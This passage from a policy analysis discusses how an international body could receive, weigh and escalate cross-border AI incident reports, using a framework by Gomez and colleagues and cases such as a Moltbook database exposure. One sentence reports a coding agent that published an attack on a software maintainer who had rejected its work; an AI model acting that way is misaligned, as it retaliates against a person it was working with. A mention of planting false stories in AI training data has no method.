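How much evidence the body needs depends on what it plans to do. Suppose that missing a real incident is four times as bad as sending a false warning. A warning then makes sense if the report has more than a 20% chance of being right, because 1 ÷ (1 + 4) = 0.2. A public accusation could ruin an innocent company, so a false one might be four times as bad as missing a real incident, and the body would need to be at least 80% sure. A report that has passed only the first screen has a 15% chance of being right and needs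 more checking. One that has also passed the second check has a 74% chance, which justifies a confidential warning to governments but not yet a public accusation.

In the welfare ministry case, nobody outside can run the software, but staff could compare the 61 letters with the medical certificates, ask the supplier's other customers about similar errors, and speak to a caseworkers' union. These checks might establish that the ministry wrongly stopped payments and that it used an automated score, but probably not that the score caused each decision. The body should therefore state its confidence in each claim separately.

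### Which incidents need an international response

A true report may still be a matter for one country. Gomez and colleagues propose a framework to help decide which incidents need international attention. They began with 27 possible factors and settled on eight criteria, which an assessor works through in order. The outcome is escalation, which calls for international mobilisation; an alert, which provides information or support; or no action.

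| Criterion | If the answer is yes | Can an outsider show it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. AI helped cause the incident | The assessment continues | Often, but perhaps with low confidence |
| 2. The system is within scope | The assessment continues | Usually |
| 3. A model gave expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone stole a dangerous model's weights, or the developer can't confirm that it controls the system | Immediate escalation | Sometimes for weapons, rarely for the others |
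| 4. The incident is part of a pattern | The assessor adds up the harm across the cluster | Partly, but the body has to match the cases |
| 5. The harm is severe or catastrophic | Escalation | For documented cases, but rarely for the total |
| 6. The incident's spread across borders calls for international coordination | Escalation, or sometimes an alert | Yes, with confirmed harm in two countries |
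| 7. Irreversible harm has consequences in other countries | Escalation | The harm often, the consequences rarely |
| 8. A near miss reveals a serious weakness that other systems may share | Alert | Often, if the outsider found the weakness |

The first criterion is fairly generous to outsiders, because the assessor keeps the case open and looks for more evidence if it isn't yet clear that AI played a part. The fourth criterion sets time limits for linking incidents: about 30 days if they share a technical cause, 60 if they involve similar uses or users, and 90 if different models behave in the same way.

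Of the ten incidents in the test, five led to escalation, two to alerts and three to no action. The five escalated incidents were a cyber-espionage campaign that used Anthropic's Claude Code, the sexualised images made with Grok, psychological harm from chatbots, a Russian influence campaign, and that campaign's attempt to plant false stories in AI training data.

One of the alerts shows how well the eighth criterion can work for outsiders. In January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz took less than three minutes to access an exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents. They found about 35,000 email addresses and 1.5 million access tokens. The tokens could have let an attacker impersonate agents, including some with permission to handle money. Moltbook secured the database within hours of hearing from the researchers. The harm was limited, but other platforms might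 have had the same weakness. The other alert concerned a coding agent that published an attack on a software maintainer who had rejected its work.

The alleged ricin plot and the Israeli military's targeting systems led to no action, for reasons described earlier. The third case was a school shooting in Canada. OpenAI had flagged the attacker's violent conversations with ChatGPT but allegedly didn't alert the police. The framework excluded the case because the AI system could have helped prevent the shooting but didn't cause it.

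#### Who sees the danger first

Gomez and colleagues conclude that for most types of incident, developers are almost the only people who can see a hazard before it causes harm, and that they have the least institutional incentive to report it. They use this to argue for compulsory reporting. The argument is a good one, because no intake form can get evidence from outsiders who don't have it.

Outsiders play a larger part once an incident is under way. By a rough count, people outside the AI developers supplied the key evidence in five of the seven incidents that led to escalation or an alert. They included security researchers, journalists, intelligence analysts and the software maintainer. That share is probably higher than for incidents in general, because the study could test only incidents that had become public.

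The Kenyan group could make a fairly strong case under this framework. It has evidence of self-harm in Brazil, and one confirmed case in Mexico would meet the sixth criterion. The group from the welfare ministry's country would have more trouble. All the known harm is in one country, and the ministry could repair most of it, apart from the missed medicine, by restoring the payments. The group's report would probably lead to no action unless the supplier sells the software elsewhere or the harm is worse than the group knows.

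That result suggests the framework has a gap when used for reports that bypass governments. It covers a country's capacity to respond, but not its government's willingness to do so. An international body would need to add willingness for cases in which the state itself caused the harm.

#### Limits of the framework

Taken literally, the sixth criterion is too easy to meet. Confirmed harm in two countries leads to escalation whatever its severity, so two minor injuries involving the same product would qualify. A body that received thousands of reports would also need to set a minimum level of harm.

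The severity scale runs from 1 to 5, and only levels 4 and 5 lead to escalation. Its numerical descriptions fit deaths and financial losses much better than distress or humiliation, and it makes no adjustment when the victims are children. The paper is also inconsistent about why the Grok case escalates. One passage attributes the escalation to the combined severity of the images, while another attributes it only to their spread across borders.

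The time limits can also split a real cluster. Investigators sometimes connected the incidents in the Russian campaign months or years later, and the framework has no way to reopen a period that has expired. A body that keeps old reports could reopen the period itself.

Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might reach different answers, and they recommend exercises in which officials, developers and members of the public work through the same cases. The framework also depends on the facts in a report being roughly right, so an international body should check reports before using it to rank them.

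### Giving the state notice and a deadline

A government should normally hear about an allegation before an international body publishes a finding on it, both because this is fair and because it makes mistakes less likely. The welfare ministry, for example, might be able to show that most of its 4,200 missing claimants lost their payments because parliament changed the eligibility rules, not because of the software.

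The international body should notify the state where the harm occurred and, if the product is foreign, the state where the company is based. The company also needs a chance to answer. If a ministry is implicated, the body should write to the foreign ministry or the country's UN mission instead, though either might pass the letter to the minister concerned.

A government's deadline for responding should depend on the harm. The WHO's 24 hours would be too short for many questions about AI, while the months that human rights committees allow would be too long for a fast-spreading product. A workable timetable might give a government 72 hours if the harm is spreading, 60 days if the harm has stopped and the records are complicated, and 14 days in most other cases.

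A government shouldn't be able to answer a report just by acknowledging it. *The Law of Stop* proposes that when deployers in the EU provide credible evidence that an AI system may need to be stopped, the authorities should have to evaluate it and give a reasoned decision within a set period. An international body could similarly ask a government what it checked, what it found and whether it will act. Numbering the questions would make it easier to see which ones the government had avoided.

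If the deadline passes, the body should send one reminder. After that, its rules could allow it to:

- continue on the evidence it already has
- warn other affected governments in confidence
- publish a summary that records the government's failure to answer

If a state doesn't respond to a report, the international body could treat the allegations as true. The Inter-American Commission on Human Rights may presume the facts in a petition if the state doesn't respond in time and no other evidence contradicts them. This gives governments a strong reason to reply, but applying the same rule to AI incidents would be risky. Some countries have nobody who could answer a technical question, and a ministry's silence reveals little about why a company's chatbot behaved as it did. A presumption makes more sense when the state ran the system and holds the records.

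When to send the notice is a separate decision from how long to wait for an answer.

| Timing of notice | Where it fits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Same day as the body accepts the report | Most reports about commercial products | Someone may alter evidence or try to identify the reporter |
| Delayed, for up to 30 days | Staff need time to save evidence or protect a witness | The harm continues when the state could have stopped it |
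| None | The state is implicated and any notice would expose the reporter | The body hears only one side |

Staff should normally give notice the same day, after they have run and saved any quick tests. Someone other than the case officer should have to give written reasons for any delay, because it is always tempting to wait for a little more evidence.

If the body hasn't notified the state, it could still use a report as a lead or count it towards a pattern, but it shouldn't publish a finding that names the state. Careful wording can sometimes let the body question the state without exposing the source. Staff could ask the ministry how many disability payments it stopped last year, which software it used and how people could appeal, instead of sending it the 61 letters. Those questions could have been prompted by any of hundreds of sources, but they wouldn't protect a group that was the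 only one in the country working on the subject.

### Objections to bypassing national authorities

Governments may object that harm on their territory is their own business, and that a foreign office shouldn't collect allegations from their citizens. The best reply is that the body would only receive information and ask questions, and each government would still decide what to do at home. The product may also be harming people in other countries. Geopolitical Monitor's *Grok Shows the World What Ungoverned AI Looks Like* makes this point about Indonesia, which could ban the chatbot within its borders but couldn't compel action elsewhere.

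Chatham House, a policy institute in London, argues that international organisations can activate their own crisis protocols without waiting for states to agree. It suggests that the UN's office for digital technology could draft protocols for AI incidents that cross borders. These would let a body start work sooner, but Chatham House would leave questions about the limits of sovereignty until later. Receiving reports is therefore fairly easy to defend, but it is much harder to justify publishing a finding against a state that never accepted the procedure, and that question remains unsettled.

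National security is a more difficult objection. Refusing classified material removes only part of the risk, because harmless-looking facts can become sensitive when someone combines them. A government may also claim secrecy just to avoid embarrassment, and an international body usually couldn't test that claim. Gomez and colleagues suggest that a framework could refer serious military incidents elsewhere, or at least record them, even if it can't assess them. Recording them would preserve some evidence, but there may be nowhere suitable to refer them, so the objection remains largely unanswered.

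Critics who say another body would duplicate existing work have a point about investigations, since a company could end up answering the same questions from five regulators and an international secretariat. A shared case number and a rule that the body waits while a competent national authority investigates would prevent most of this duplication. The International Criminal Court similarly steps in only when states are unwilling or genuinely unable to act.

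However, Schwab and colleagues found nobody responsible for combining reports from different countries. The Future Society's *The Case for Cross-Border AI Incident Infrastructure* (2026) calls existing ways of sharing information about cross-border AI risks inadequate. An international body that combined reports would fill this gap, which is a good answer to the duplication objection.

A direct route might also weaken national institutes. If the best evidence goes to Geneva, officials in Nairobi get less practice and have a weaker case for a larger budget. Schwab and colleagues warn that the places least able to detect AI failures would also find them hardest to absorb. Sending national authorities a copy of each report by default would help, because they would see some reports they would otherwise miss. The body could also share its tests and train local staff. These measures are reasonable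 in principle, but they depend on money that donors may not provide, and there is no experience yet to show whether national offices would gain or lose.

Finally, states can stop cooperating, as some did with the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. Individuals and civil society groups can take a case directly to the court only if the state concerned has made a declaration allowing it. Rwanda withdrew its declaration in 2016, Tanzania in 2019, and Benin and Côte d'Ivoire in 2020. The court ruled that Rwanda's withdrawal took effect only after a year and didn't end pending cases, but after that year people could no longer bring new cases against Rwanda directly.

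An AI body could reduce the incentive to leave by accepting reports about every country, whether or not its government cooperates. A state that withdrew would lose its advance notice and its right to reply, but the body would still receive reports about it. That might persuade a small or medium-sized country to stay, but it would have less effect on the United States, where many of the leading developers are based. If the US government refused to answer, the body could still test public chatbots and collect evidence from victims, but it would lose the help of the government best placed to obtain those companies' internal records.
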